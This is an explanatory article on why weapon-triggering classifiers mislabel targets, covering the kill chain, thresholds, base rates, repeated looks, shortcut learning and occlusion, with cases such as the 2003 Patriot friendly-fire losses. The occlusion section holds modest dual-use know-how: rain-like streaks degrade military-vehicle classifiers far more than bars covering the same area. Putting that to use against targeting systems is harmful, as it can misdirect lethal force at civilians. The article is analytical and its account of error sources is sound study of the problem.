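# How machine classifiers that trigger weapons fail: false alarms, deception and misidentified targets

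## From sensor reading to permission to fire

Some weapons fire, or recommend firing, when software called a classifier places a sensed object in a category such as "ballistic missile", "submarine" or "tank". A classifier trigger is a classifier whose label or score decides, or largely decides, whether the weapon may fire. Air-defence batteries, sea mines, radar-hunting munitions and a growing number of attack drones use one. Such triggers predate the current interest in artificial intelligence. According to Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (2026), Israel's Harpy drone has been able to find and destroy radar transmitters without an operator choosing each one since the early 1990s, which arguably makes it an autonomous weapon.

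A wrong label can lead to a missile being fired at an airliner or let an incoming missile through. How that happens depends on where labeling comes in a longer chain of steps, most of which can fail in their own ways.

### The decision chain

Military writers call the sequence from finding a target to striking it the kill chain, and often divide it into identifying, tracking and engaging. Dividing it into nine smaller steps makes an error easier to locate.

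| Step | What goes in | What comes out | What a person can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensing | Radar echoes, heat, sound, light | A stream of measurements | Choose where and when the sensor operates |
| Detection | Measurements | A report that something is present, with a position | Adjust the sensitivity |
| Tracking | Successive detections | One object with a path and a speed | Drop or merge tracks |
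| Classification | The object's measured features | Candidate categories | Correct the label, given time and a second view |
| Score | The fit between features and category | A number for each category | Read it, if the display shows it |
| Threshold | The number | "Target" or "not a target" | Set it beforehand |
| Engagement rule | The label, plus place, time and any required consent | Permission to fire, or refusal | Approve, veto, or write the rule in advance |
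| Arming | Permission and physical signs of launch | A warhead able to explode | Withhold arming; on some weapons, abort in flight |
| Detonation | A signal from the fuze | An explosion | Nothing |

The early steps are measurement. A radar sends out a pulse, and an echo that returns after *t* seconds puts the reflecting object at a distance of *ct*/2, where *c* is the speed of light, so a delay of one millisecond means 150 kilometres. Detection software reports an object when its echo stands far enough above the background noise. Tracking software joins successive reports into a path. Two positions three kilometres and ten seconds apart give a speed of 300 metres per second. If the software joins reports from two different aircraft, the calculated speed belongs to neither, and every later step relies on it.

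The classifier compares the measurements with a target profile, the sensed features that the weapon treats as signs of a valid target. These are usually heat, movement, shape and speed, according to Outlook India's *Who Decides What Gets Hit?*, which describes the Red Cross's position on autonomous weapons. The comparison produces a score, and the system treats the object as a target if the score is above a threshold that someone chose, usually well before the object appeared.

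Most of the public argument about autonomy concerns the engagement rule, which turns a classifier's label into permission to fire. US policy distinguishes weapons by what the operator does. Under the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), or Directive 3000.09, a semi-autonomous weapon engages only individual targets or specific target groups that an operator has selected. An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and engages targets without further intervention. Operator-supervised weapons are autonomous weapons whose engagements a person can stop. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) describes semi-autonomous weapons as having a human "in the loop", supervised weapons as having one "on the loop" and other autonomous weapons as having one "out of the loop".

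One machine can fit several of these descriptions. Anduril, an American defence company, has marketed its Altius drones as having an operator "on the loop", but in 2023 its chief executive described an arrangement in which the operator makes the final call on each target, according to Just Security. The same classifier may be used in both cases, but its output counts as permission to fire when the operator is on the loop and as advice when the operator makes the final call.

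Even when a human chooses the target, the classifier can still play a part in the final decision. Some homing missiles lock on only after launch. The operator picks a target, the missile flies towards it, and the seeker in its nose switches on and homes in on whatever matches its target profile. The Department of Defense classes such missiles as semi-autonomous if they rely on tactics and procedures to maximize the chance that only the selected targets are in the area the seeker searches. If another vehicle drives into that area, the operator's choice no longer protects it, and the seeker has to rule it out using the target profile.

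A fuze typically keeps the warhead from arming until it senses something like the acceleration of launch. This requirement is an interlock, a separate condition that must hold before the weapon can fire or arm. It protects the crew that handles the weapon but does not check whether the classifier labeled the target correctly.

### Three designs

An air-defence battery's radar gives little idea of what a distant object looks like, so the software classifies each track by its behaviour: speed, altitude, heading, rate of descent and how well the path fits a ballistic arc. It may also use the result of an IFF (identification friend or foe) query, a radio challenge that friendly aircraft answer with a coded reply. A missile 50 kilometres away, closing at 1,000 metres per second, arrives in 50 seconds, and in that time the crew must notice the track, understand it and act. This is why there are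 automatic modes, in which the system engages unless a person stops it. The weakness of the design is that different objects can produce similar measurements, as when American Patriot batteries shot down friendly aircraft during the 2003 Iraq war after classifying them as missiles.

A simple influence mine fires when a sensor reading crosses a threshold. The reading may be the disturbance a steel hull causes in the Earth's magnetic field, the noise of a ship's propellers, or the drop in water pressure beneath a passing ship. More elaborate mines require a magnetic and an acoustic reading within the same few seconds, or let a set number of ships pass first. No crew is there to overrule the mine, so the last human decision is to lay it, possibly weeks before it explodes. The Harpy works similarly, but it moves, and its trigger is a radar's radio emission. Few civilian objects transmit like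 an air-defence radar, so this profile is narrower than "large steel hull", but it doesn't indicate who is standing next to the antenna. US Department of Defense Directive 3000.09 excludes mines but would cover a US munition built like the Harpy.

The third design is a drone whose onboard computer runs an image model, which draws boxes around objects in camera frames and gives each a label and a score. Designers put the model on the drone because jamming can cut the radio link to the pilot in the last stretch of flight, when the drone most needs guidance. *Defining Autonomy*, a paper from the Washington research institute CSIS, reports that this kind of automatic target recognition is already routine in Ukraine. It usually supports people rather than replacing them. A typical strike with a single small drone still involves three to six people, including a commander who decides whether to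 engage. In Operation Spiderweb, Ukraine's June 2025 attack on airfields deep inside Russia, operators selected the final target groups on their screens, and onboard vision could identify and prioritise targets after the signal dropped.

Sources disagree on whether any drone has gone further. According to Just Security, Russia's V2U can reportedly find, select and attack a target without an operator. CSIS calls the V2U the closest anyone has come to full autonomy aboard a drone and says nobody has yet fielded a fully autonomous one, but later in the same paper it describes Russia as "already fielding fully autonomous systems". Some analysts also call the use of the Turkish Kargu-2 in Libya fully autonomous, which the manufacturer disputes. These disputes are hard to settle partly because wreckage can reveal a computer and an image model but is a poor guide to which steps a person performed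 during the attack.

The classifier can also run on the ground rather than on the munition, in software that merges feeds from many sensors and assigns targets to many drones. CSIS argues that the definition of an autonomous weapon should include such software. For tracing errors, this is right, because a wrong label from a ground system can misdirect more weapons than one aboard a single drone.

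### Hand-written rules and learned models

A hand-written rule for the air-defence battery might classify a track as a ballistic missile if its speed exceeds 900 metres per second (an invented figure), its path fits a ballistic arc within a set tolerance, and no IFF reply has arrived. Such a rule is attractive because an engineer can read it, work out which other objects would satisfy it, and change one number without touching the rest.

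Nobody writes the condition inside a learned model. Engineers gather images, people label them, and a training procedure adjusts the model's numerical parameters, often millions of them, until its outputs agree with the labels as often as possible. For a new image a typical model computes a raw number *z* for each category and converts these into scores with the softmax formula:

*p*(*k*) = exp(*z*ₖ) / Σⱼ exp(*z*ⱼ)

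If the raw numbers are 3 for "tank", 1 for "truck" and 0 for "tractor", the scores are about 0.84, 0.11 and 0.04. The vehicle then counts as a target if the threshold is 0.8, but not if it is 0.9.

These scores always add up to one across the categories on the list, so a model with no category for ambulances still divides the whole score for an ambulance among tanks, trucks and tractors. The scores match how often the model is right only if it is well calibrated. In a well-calibrated model, 84 per cent of the vehicles given a tank score of 0.84 are tanks.

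Rules tend to fail in cases that the people who wrote them did not foresee. The same track data will then produce the same wrong answer every time, and an investigator can usually find the line of code responsible. A learned model can fail because it relies on a feature that happened to separate the training images, such as the ground under the tanks, and no single line of code is responsible for that error. Retraining the model on new images to correct it can also change its answers on old ones. This is a good reason for the American requirement, as the Congressional Research Service summarises it, that a system be tested again if machine learning changes its operating state.

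A hand-written rule can be easy to read and still match a friendly aircraft, so legibility alone does not make rules safe. Rules are also barely usable for camera images, because nobody has managed to write a pixel description of a tank that works for every angle, distance and kind of light. Many weapons will therefore combine the two methods. A learned model will label the object, and hand-written conditions, such as a minimum score, a map boundary or a time limit, will determine what the weapon may do with that label.

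### False positives and false negatives

In a hypothetical trial, a drone's image model examines 100 vehicles, 20 of which are tanks. The tanks are the only valid targets in this trial.

| | Model's label: "tank" | Model's label: "not a tank" |
|---|---|---|
| **Really a tank (20)** | 18 correct | 2 false negatives |
| **Really something else (80)** | 4 false positives | 76 correct |

A false positive is an object that is not a valid target but that the system classifies as one. A false negative is a valid target, or a real threat, that the system misses or takes for something else. The model in the trial is right 94 times out of 100, but that figure doesn't show that it wrongly labelled four vehicles as tanks, which is what matters most to the people inside them. False negatives matter too, because a model that never labelled anything a tank would produce no false positives and score 80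 out of 100, yet be useless as a weapon. The Department of Defense also accepts this trade-off, defining the minimising of failures as reducing unintended engagements to an acceptable level while still meeting the mission's objectives.

How bad each error is depends on the weapon. A false negative is usually a lost opportunity for a drone hunting tanks, but it lets a missile through when a battery is defending a city. Where an operator must consent to each shot, a false positive leads to a shot only if the operator accepts it.

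### Object type and lawful target

The trial assumed that "tank" and "valid target" meant the same thing, which is not true in war. Under Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, adopted in 1977, an object is a military objective only if it makes an effective contribution to military action through its nature, location, purpose or use, and its destruction, capture or neutralisation offers a definite military advantage in the circumstances at the time. Even then, an attacker must not attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive in relation to that advantage.

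Very little of this is visible in an image of the object. A tank may be a burnt-out wreck or a museum piece, it may belong to an ally, its crew may be surrendering, or it may stand in a street full of people. Conversely, a civilian lorry carrying shells can be a lawful target but match no profile. A model can also correctly identify an object that should never have been on the target list. This may have happened in Zaporizhzhia in July 2026, when a drone hit a petrol station after apparently selecting what investigators believe were propane tanks, as Outlook India reports. A target profile therefore stands in for a legal judgement that people made earlier about a kind of object in an expected setting, and its reliability depends on how accurate their expectations were.

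US policy partly reflects this. An operator may select a "specific target group", such as a particular formation of enemy tanks, but a class or model of tank does not qualify. A weapon sent to attack any tank of a given model is therefore autonomous under the directive, however well it recognises that model. The distinction is less clear in practice. In a hypothetical case from Just Security, a brigade launches a drone swarm at a tank formation that reconnaissance spotted 20 minutes earlier. By the time the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered for cover. The swarm can still recognise tanks, but it may be unable to tell whether a given tank belonged to the formation the commander approved.

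### Unintended engagements and their causes

An engagement is one use of the weapon against one object. In Directive 3000.09, the Department of Defense defines an unintended engagement as force used on people or things that "commanders or operators did not intend to be the targets" of American operations. The definition includes collateral damage beyond what the law of war, the rules of engagement and the commander's intent allow. A presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 ordered the directive updated within 90 days, but no new text was public at the end of September, according to Adevărul's *SUA și Rusia au slăbit regulile privind controlul armelor autonome*, a Romanian report relaying the Washington Post.

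The 2012 version of the definition, which the Federation of American Scientists quoted when it came out, covered force "resulting in damage" to unintended persons or objects. The later version dropped that condition, so a missile that a battery fires at an allied aircraft counts even if it misses. False negatives fall outside the definition because they involve no use of force. A weapon that correctly recognises an enemy tank but kills a crowd beside it may still have carried out an unintended engagement.

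Wrong labels have three main sources. The first is misrecognition, an ordinary mistake in conditions like those the designers prepared for, with no enemy interference. The second is distribution shift, a difference between the data used to train or test a model and the data it receives in use, such as images of snow when all the training images showed summer. Hand-written rules have the same problem when conditions differ from those their writers assumed. The third is deception, in which an opponent builds a decoy, paints a misleading pattern or feeds a sensor false signals. The Department of Defense's list of causes of failure, which has hardly changed since 2012, includes decoys, spoofing and "unanticipated situations on the battlefield" but not plain misrecognition. This is a real gap, even though the list is expressly open-ended, because a learned model that mislabels 4 vehicles in 80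 may have no coding error or malfunction and may be performing exactly as its tests predicted.

Other failures can cause the same damage even when the classifier works correctly. A navigation error can take a drone into the wrong valley, where it correctly recognises a tank that belongs to an ally. A weapon can select the right vehicle, but a fuze error makes the warhead explode too late and hit the house behind it. A commander using old intelligence may draw the search area around a refugee column, or jamming may block an order to abort. Training the model on more pictures of tanks would not help in any of these cases.

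To separate them, an investigator has to ask what label the classifier gave, whether it was correct, and what data the classifier received. The last question matters because an error at one stage can cause errors at later ones. If tracking software merges two aircraft into one track and so gives an airliner the speed of a missile, a sound classification rule will label the airliner "missile". If investigators record only the wrong label, engineers will rewrite the rule and leave the fault in the tracker.

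## How thresholds and base rates set the number of false alarms

In the hypothetical trial above, the drone's image model labelled 18 of 20 tanks correctly and mistook 4 of 80 other vehicles for tanks. Those figures are for one threshold. If an engineer changes the threshold, the same model makes a different mix of errors.

### Moving the threshold

Suppose the trial used a threshold of 0.8, and the engineer reruns it on the same 100 vehicles at three other thresholds. The hit rate is the share of real tanks that the model labels as tanks, and the false-positive rate is the share of other vehicles that it labels as tanks.

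| Threshold | Tanks found (of 20) | Others labelled "tank" (of 80) | Hit rate | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 19 | 12 | 95% | 15% |
| 0.8 | 18 | 4 | 90% | 5% |
| 0.9 | 14 | 1 | 70% | 1.25% |
| 0.99 | 6 | 0 | 30% | 0% |

A receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots the hit rate (vertical) against the false-positive rate (horizontal) for every possible threshold. Machine learning adopted it from signal detection theory. Provost and Fawcett describe the graph's corners and diagonal in *Robust Classification for Imprecise Environments*. The bottom left corner represents a system that never raises an alarm, and the top right corner one that always does. A perfect classifier would be in the top left corner, and random guessing falls on the diagonal. A hand-written rule with fixed numbers is a single point on the graph, but an engineer can trace a curve by varying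 one of its limits, such as the minimum speed for a ballistic missile.

Changing the threshold only moves the system along its ROC curve, and other adjustments often do the same. *Learning when data sets are imbalanced and when costs are unequal* (Maloof, 2003) compared three adjustments on one problem: changing the mix of training examples, moving the threshold, and setting the learning procedure to weight one kind of error more heavily. All three produced classifiers on the same ROC curve. To get fewer false positives without missing more tanks, the designers need a better curve, which usually means a better sensor, more informative measurements or a better model.

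### The cost of each error

Which point on the curve is best depends on how bad each error is. Let *p* be the probability that an object is a real threat, C_FP the cost of firing at something that is not a threat, and C_FN the cost of holding fire against something that is. Firing is a mistake with probability 1 − *p*, so its expected cost is (1 − *p*) × C_FP. Holding fire is a mistake with probability *p*, and its expected cost is *p* × C_FN. Firing is the cheaper choice when

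(1 − *p*) × C_FP < *p* × C_FN

Adding *p* × C_FP to both sides gives C_FP < *p* × (C_FP + C_FN), and dividing by the bracket gives the rule:

fire only if *p* > C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN)

Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, sets out this rule for any decision between two classes. The version here assigns no cost to correct decisions, although destroying a real missile still uses up an interceptor. Ling and Sheng (2008), in *Cost-Sensitive Learning and the Class Imbalance Problem*, show that a subtraction accounts for this, so C_FN becomes the damage the missile would have done minus the price of the interceptor. The threshold depends only on the ratio of the two costs, so doubling both leaves it unchanged.

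If firing at the wrong object is nine times as bad as letting a real target go, the threshold is 9 / (9 + 1), or 0.9. If letting the target go is nine times as bad, the threshold is 1 / (1 + 9), or 0.1.

A ship under missile attack is close to the 0.1 case. A missile that gets through may kill dozens of sailors, and the crew has no second chance to stop it. If no friendly or civilian aircraft are nearby, a mistaken shot may waste only an interceptor. For a drone hunting tanks over a town, 0.9 is probably too low. The operators can look for a missed tank again tomorrow, but a vehicle the model mistakes for a tank may be a bus full of people. If they consider a mistaken strike 99 times as bad as a missed tank, the threshold is 0.99.

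At a threshold of 0.1, the rule can recommend firing at an object that is probably harmless. In Elkan's commercial example, a bank may be rational to refuse a large card payment even though it is most likely legitimate. But a wrongly refused payment only annoys a customer. The ship's threshold makes sense only while a mistaken shot would do much less harm than failing to fire at a real threat, and if an airliner passes overhead, the mistaken shot can become the worse error within minutes. The formula also doesn't determine how bad each error is, so somebody has to decide, for example, how many escaped tanks are as bad as one destroyed bus. Any fixed threshold implies an answer, even if nobody discussed the question.

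Both kinds of harm occurred in Kuwait in March 2026. On 1 March an Iranian drone evaded defences and killed six American soldiers at Port Shuaiba, according to a US Army investigation described in Arab Times' *Iran's Shahed Drone Killed 6 US Soldiers in Kuwait After Evading Defenses* (2026). Early the next day Kuwaiti forces mistakenly shot down three American F-15E fighters, whose six crew members survived, as Reuters' *Kuwait mistakenly shoots down three US fighter planes* (2026) reports. Neither loss is a proven classifier error. A drone can evade defences without any software mislabelling it, and Israel National News' *American F-15s were shot down due to mistaken identification*, relaying the Wall Street Journal, attributes the F-15 losses to missiles from a Kuwaiti F/A-18. Still, the drone attack gave anyone setting a threshold in Kuwait that week a reason to lower it, and the shootdowns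 gave them a reason to raise it.

Accuracy, the most familiar measure of a classifier, hides this choice. *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation* (Flores, Schiff and colleagues, 2025) shows that ranking classifiers by accuracy amounts to assuming that both kinds of error are equally bad. An accuracy figure for a targeting model therefore treats destroying a bus the same as missing a tank. Flores and colleagues used a language model to review 2,610 papers from three 2024 conferences, and accuracy was the most common measure at two of them. When nobody can state exactly how much worse one error is than the other, they propose averaging the expected harm over a plausible range of ratios. A commander who thinks a false positive is between 5 and 50 times as bad as a miss would want test results for thresholds from about 0.83 to 0.98.

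### Why the base rate matters

The cost rule uses *p*, the probability that this particular object is a threat. That probability depends on both the classifier's error rates and the base rate, which is the share of real targets among everything the system examines.

In the trial, 20 of 100 vehicles were tanks. The model detected 18 of them (90 per cent) and mislabelled 4 of the other 80 vehicles as tanks (5 per cent), so 18 of the 22 vehicles it labelled as tanks were tanks. If the same model were used over a town with 5 tanks among 5,000 vehicles, with the same threshold and error rates, it would detect an average of 4.5 tanks and mislabel about 250 other vehicles as tanks. Fewer than 2 in 100 of the vehicles it labelled as tanks would be tanks, because tanks make up a much smaller share of the vehicles in the town than in the trial.

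Positive predictive value is the share of objects classified as targets that really are targets. Let *b* be the base rate, *h* the hit rate and *f* the false-positive rate. Of all the objects examined, a fraction *b* × *h* are real targets with the right label, and a fraction (1 − *b*) × *f* are other objects with the label "target". So

positive predictive value = *bh* / (*bh* + (1 − *b*)*f*)

This is Bayes' rule, and it applies equally to hand-written rules and learned models. It is often easier to use with odds, the ratio of real targets to everything else. The odds that a labelled object is a real target equal the odds before classification, *b* / (1 − *b*), multiplied by *h* / *f*.

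During 30 days of the 2003 Iraq war, the American-led coalition's Patriot batteries engaged 9 ballistic missiles while its aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, or individual flights, according to the Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the US Secretary of Defense. The Board called this a 4,000-to-1 ratio of friendly to enemy objects, though its figures give about 4,600 to 1.

Imagine a classifier that catches 99 per cent of missiles and wrongly flags only 0.1 per cent of sorties, with one decision per flight. It would give about 9 true alarms (0.99 × 9 = 8.9) and 41 false ones (0.001 × 41,000). Only 18 per cent of its alarms would be right. Lowering the false-positive rate changes the picture as follows, with the hit rate still at 99 per cent:

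| False-positive rate | False alarms in 41,000 sorties | Share of alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 410 | 2% |
| 0.1% | 41 | 18% |
| 0.01% | 4.1 | 68% |
| 0.001% | 0.41 | 96% |
| 0.00022% | 0.09 | 99% |

For 99 per cent of its alarms to be correct, the system can raise only about 2 false alarms per million sorties, or one in eleven wars of this size. Catching more missiles barely raises the share of correct alarms. Even if the classifier with the 0.1 per cent false-positive rate caught all nine missiles, only 18 per cent of its alarms would be correct.

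Accuracy is even more misleading here than it was for the tanks. The classifier in the example is about 99.90 per cent accurate, but software that never labelled anything a missile would be 99.98 per cent accurate.

Provost and Fawcett show how to combine costs and base rates. The best operating point on a smooth ROC curve is where its slope equals

(C_FP × (1 − *b*)) / (C_FN × *b*)

Suppose commanders consider a missed missile 100 times as bad as a shot at a friendly aircraft. With the Iraqi numbers, the slope is still about 46, so lowering the threshold is worthwhile only while each extra percentage point of false positives adds at least 46 points to the hit rate. Since the hit rate cannot exceed 100 per cent, the best threshold gives a false-positive rate of at most about 2 per cent, and much less on a good curve. When there are few missiles among thousands of friendly aircraft, even people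 who fear missiles far more than friendly fire should want a strict classifier.

In a heavy attack the conclusion reverses. If 90 missiles arrive while 10 friendly aircraft are in the air, the same hypothetical classifier produces 89 correct alarms and, on average, 0.01 false alarms. The Defense Science Board made a similar point about the real Patriot system. Its largely automatic operating protocol was designed for heavy missile attacks, so it poorly suited a war in which nearly everything in the sky was friendly.

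### The actual record in Iraq

The real batteries did much better than the hypothetical classifier. In *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, a review for the US Army Research Laboratory, Hawley (2007) counts 11 engagements by American Patriot units, nine of them against ballistic missiles. In the other two, which killed three airmen, the system misclassified a British Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars, and a US Navy F/A-18 as a ballistic missile. So 18 per cent of the engagements were wrong, compared with 82 per cent of the alarms in the example.

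Two friendly aircraft in 41,000 sorties is roughly one per 20,000, about 22 times the rate at which 99 per cent of engagements would be correct. The Army did not consider this a good result, and Hawley calls the share of friendly-fire engagements unacceptable.

The rate of one in 20,000 measures the crew and the machine together, because a wrong label on the screen led to a shot only when the crew fired or let the system fire. In the Tornado case, the crew had less than ten seconds to decide and had learned to trust the software. The machine may also have mislabelled other aircraft that crews recognised in time, in which case its own false-positive rate was higher than one in 20,000.

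The number of sorties is also a rough denominator. The U.S. Air Force's *Operation IRAQI FREEDOM* (2003), a statistical summary from the end of the campaign, lists 41,404 sorties but does not show how many came within range of a Patriot battery. Not all of them did, so the error rate per sortie within range is higher than the rate per sortie overall. The total also includes 9,064 tanker flights and 7,676 airlift flights, whose large, slow aircraft are less likely to resemble a missile. Both aircraft that the Patriots shot down were fast jets, and dividing by the 20,228 sorties in the summary's fighter category gives about one loss per 10,000.

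The nine missiles in the earlier calculation were only those that threatened areas under Patriot protection. The Air Force summary lists 19 launches of surface-to-surface missiles in all. Using 19 instead would raise the share of correct alarms from 18 to 31 per cent, so most alarms would still be false. Two losses are also too few to estimate the underlying rate with any precision.

### Scores from balanced training data

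Real missiles are rare, so a model trained on data in their true proportion may learn to classify everything as an aircraft, which is nearly always right. Engineers therefore often balance the training set so that half the examples are missiles. The model's scores then reflect a missile rate of one half, which is much higher than the real rate.

Elkan derived the correction. In terms of odds, it means multiplying the odds in the score by the real odds and dividing by the odds in the training data. A score of 0.99 means odds of 99 to 1. The training odds were 1 to 1, and the odds in Iraq were 9 to 41,000. So

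99 × (9 / 41,000) ≈ 0.022

Odds of 0.022 to 1 are a probability of about 2 per cent, so an operator who reads "0.99, missile" on the screen is almost certainly looking at a friendly aircraft.

For the real probability to be 90 per cent, the balanced model would have to give a score of about 0.99998. A display with two decimal places would show the operator 1.00 both for that score and for a score of 0.995, which at this base rate means a real probability of only about 4 per cent.

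Ling and Sheng point out that doubling the share of positive examples has the same effect as treating a false negative as twice as bad. By that logic, if a model was trained on balanced classes and not corrected for the real base rate, a crew that fires whenever it scores above 0.5 acts as if a missed missile were about 4,600 times as bad as a shot at a friendly aircraft. That ratio might be defensible in a particular battle, but it is unlikely that anyone chose it.

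Engineers can still reasonably train on balanced data if they use the formula to correct the scores afterwards, and Elkan recommends this when they do not know the base rate in advance. But the correction assumes that the scores were calibrated for the balanced data, and that missiles and aircraft each look the same in use as in training, with only their proportions changing. Someone also has to estimate the current base rate, and an estimate made on a quiet morning may be badly wrong an hour later if a raid begins.

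### Repeated looks at one object

The calculations so far gave the classifier one decision per flight. In practice a radar or camera examines the same object again and again, and every look is another chance to get it wrong. If each look has a probability *q* of producing a false positive, the looks are independent, and a single wrong label is enough to fire, the probability of at least one wrong label in *n* looks is

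1 − (1 − *q*)ⁿ

A drone camera running at 30 frames per second takes 18,000 frames of a bus in ten minutes. If the model mistakes the bus for a tank in one frame per 100,000, the chance of at least one error in those ten minutes is about 16 per cent. Small error rates also add up with radar. The Defense Science Board estimated that, with some 60 Patriot fire units deployed and 41,000 flights, there were millions of possible observations of friendly aircraft. If there were two million, the two wrong engagements would be one per million observations.

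One way to reduce false alarms is to require two matching labels, from separate looks, before the weapon may fire. If the looks were independent, the hypothetical missile classifier's false-positive rate would fall from 0.001 for one look to 0.001 × 0.001, or one in a million, for two. The expected number of false alarms would drop from 41 to 0.04. The system would still catch 98 per cent of the missiles, and 99.5 per cent of its alarms would be correct.

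In practice, errors on successive looks are correlated, because whatever caused the first error is usually still there. An aircraft descending steeply towards its base is still descending steeply one second later, and a faulty transponder that did not answer the first IFF query will probably not answer the next.

Suppose that when the classifier mislabels an aircraft, the second look repeats the error half the time. The expected false alarms then fall only to about 20, a much smaller reduction than the multiplication gave, and just 30 per cent of alarms are right.

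Dependence between frames also makes the 16 per cent figure for the bus too high. If all 18,000 frames shared the same source of error, they would count as a single look, and the chance of a wrong label during the flight would stay at one in 100,000. But if the error did occur, it would last the whole ten minutes, and waiting for more frames would not expose it.

Software that treats multiple looks at an object as independent will therefore be overconfident. Elkan describes the same fault in naive Bayesian classifiers, which assume that an object's measurements are independent within each class. Their probabilities tend to be too close to 0 or 1, though they usually rank objects in the right order. In the missile example, such software would give a track with two "missile" labels a 99.5 per cent probability of being a missile, when the real probability is 30 per cent.

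## How classifiers misrecognise objects without enemy interference

Even without enemy interference, a classifier can make the same error from one look to the next. The cause may be a hedge that hides half the vehicle, or a pattern the model learned in training that has little to do with vehicles.

### From pixels to a label

An image model starts with a grid of brightness values. Its early layers respond to edges and patches of texture, and later layers combine these into larger patterns. The result is a list of numbers called features, typically several hundred or more. For each category *k*, the model multiplies every feature *f* by a weight *w* set during training, then adds up the products and a constant:

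*z*ₖ = *w*ₖ₁*f*₁ + *w*ₖ₂*f*₂ + … + *b*ₖ

The softmax formula then converts these raw numbers into scores.

A simplified model might have three named features, a long barrel, tracks and mud, although features in real models rarely have names. Each is 1 if present and 0 if absent. Their weights, in that order, are 3, 1 and 2 for "tank" and 0, 2 and 0 for "tractor", and the constants are zero. A tracked tractor on a road gets a raw number of 1 for "tank" and 2 for "tractor", so its tank score is 0.27. If the farmer drives it into a muddy field, the raw number for "tank" rises to 3 and the tank score to 0.73. Mud has a weight because many tanks in the training photographs stood in it, and training gives weight to any feature that helps separate the categories, even one that belongs to the ground.

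Radar models work much the same way. Synthetic aperture radar (SAR) builds a picture of the ground from echoes that a moving aircraft or satellite collects along its path, and each pixel records the strength of the echo. In *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?*, Shaya (2026) was able to use a network first trained on photographs by copying each grey radar image into its three colour channels.

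### Look-alikes and missing detail

Classifiers mostly confuse objects that look alike. *An Open-Source Two-Stage Computer Vision Pipeline for Fine-Grained Vehicle Classification* (2026) reports a test on civilian vehicles in which the model labelled 45 of 1,416 passenger cars as SUVs and none as trucks or buses. *Toward Unified Fine-Grained Vehicle Classification and Automatic License Plate Recognition* (2026) reports mix-ups between cars and compact pickups built on the same platform.

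If a weapon's classifier mistakes a T-72 tank for a T-90, the error makes no difference when both belong to the enemy, but mistaking a civilian lorry for a military one may kill the driver. Hand-written rules can also confuse one kind of object with another. Just Security's *The Machine Got it Wrong?* points out that a rule that marks anything flying towards a base at more than 300 knots as a threat will also mark airliners.

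Objects that are easy to tell apart up close can look alike at a distance because they cover fewer pixels. At a range of one kilometre, a camera with 640 pixels across a 30-degree field of view captures a strip about 536 metres wide. A seven-metre tank then covers about eight pixels and a rifle about one. At 100 metres, the tank covers about 84 pixels.

When something partly hides a vehicle, a classifier's accuracy depends on the pattern of the cover as well as its total area. Van Woerden, Burghouts and colleagues (2025), in *Occlusion Robustness of CLIP for Military Vehicle Classification*, placed grey shapes over photographs of 18 types of military vehicle. One model correctly named 81 per cent of the uncovered vehicles. Its accuracy fell by 21.6 percentage points when six vertical bars covered about 80 per cent of the image, but by 60.2 points when thin streaks resembling rain covered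 about the same area. The streaks break up every part of the vehicle, while the bars leave whole parts visible. Heat maps for another model showed its response spreading from the vehicle to the background when streaks covered only 20 per cent of the image.

Extra training on clean photographs did not fix this and could make it worse. When van Woerden and colleagues retrained only the final layer of a third model, its accuracy on uncovered vehicles rose from 55.6 to 84.0 per cent in their results table (88.0 in their abstract). But when snow-like dots covered 30 per cent of the image, the retrained version got 43.1 per cent right, compared with 49.1 per cent for the original.

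### Shortcuts

A model has learned a shortcut when it relies on something that accompanied the object in training, like the mud in the tractor example, instead of the object itself. In the best-known case, described in *Why Should I Trust You?*, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) trained a classifier to tell wolves from huskies using 20 photographs, chosen so that every wolf had snow behind it and no husky did. On 60 more photographs, it labelled the animal a wolf if there was snow or a light background at the bottom of the picture and a husky otherwise, regardless of the animal's colour or pose.

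They then showed ten of its answers to 27 graduate students who had all taken a machine-learning course. The classifier got eight right but misidentified a wolf without snow and a husky with snow. Ten of the students trusted it to work well in the real world, and only 12 mentioned the snow or background as something it might be using. The students then saw the same pictures with marks showing which parts had most influenced each answer. This time 25 mentioned the background, and only 3 still trusted the classifier.

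Because Ribeiro and colleagues built the fault in deliberately, their experiment can't show how common shortcuts are. It was also small and had no comparison group that looked at the pictures twice without explanations. Still, more than half the students missed the pattern at first, even though they had time to think and both errors fit it. In *War and Technology*, French uses the experiment to warn soldiers not to trust a classifier just because its first results look good.

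Classifiers can often identify a vehicle from the ground around it, a shortcut unintentionally present in MSTAR, a public collection of radar images of ten military vehicles that has been the field's main benchmark for more than 25 years. Shaya's network named 99.1 per cent of its MSTAR test vehicles correctly. He then blanked out the central 96 × 96 pixels of each 128 × 128 image, which removed the vehicle and left a narrow frame of ground, and trained the same kind of network on what remained. It still named 73.3 per cent of the vehicles correctly, compared with 10 per cent for guessing. On ATRNet-STAR, a newer collection of 40 civilian vehicle types, accuracy was 90.8 per cent with the vehicle and 63.3 per cent without it, compared with 2.5 per cent for guessing.

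This proves that the background reveals the correct label, but not that a network trained on whole images relies on it, because the background-only result came from a separately trained network. A study by Belloni and colleagues, which Shaya cites, tested that directly by blanking out the background. This reduced a trained classifier's accuracy on MSTAR from 98 to 33 per cent, nearly as much as hiding the vehicle did. Part of that loss may come from the blank area itself, which was absent from the training images. But Shaya also found that networks trained on the vehicle alone did better on scenes absent from the training data.

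Training on more radar images does not necessarily remove the shortcut. A network pretrained on about 180,000 radar images scored 4 to 6 points higher than the one pretrained on photographs when the vehicle was missing from the image. The two scored almost the same on whole images, so a buyer who compared only the usual accuracy figures would not have noticed the difference.

### Objects outside the model's list

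A standard softmax model makes a forced choice among the labels on its list, so it gives an ambulance one of those labels even if none of them fits. A hand-written rule can easily return "no match" instead, and the object then does not count as a target.

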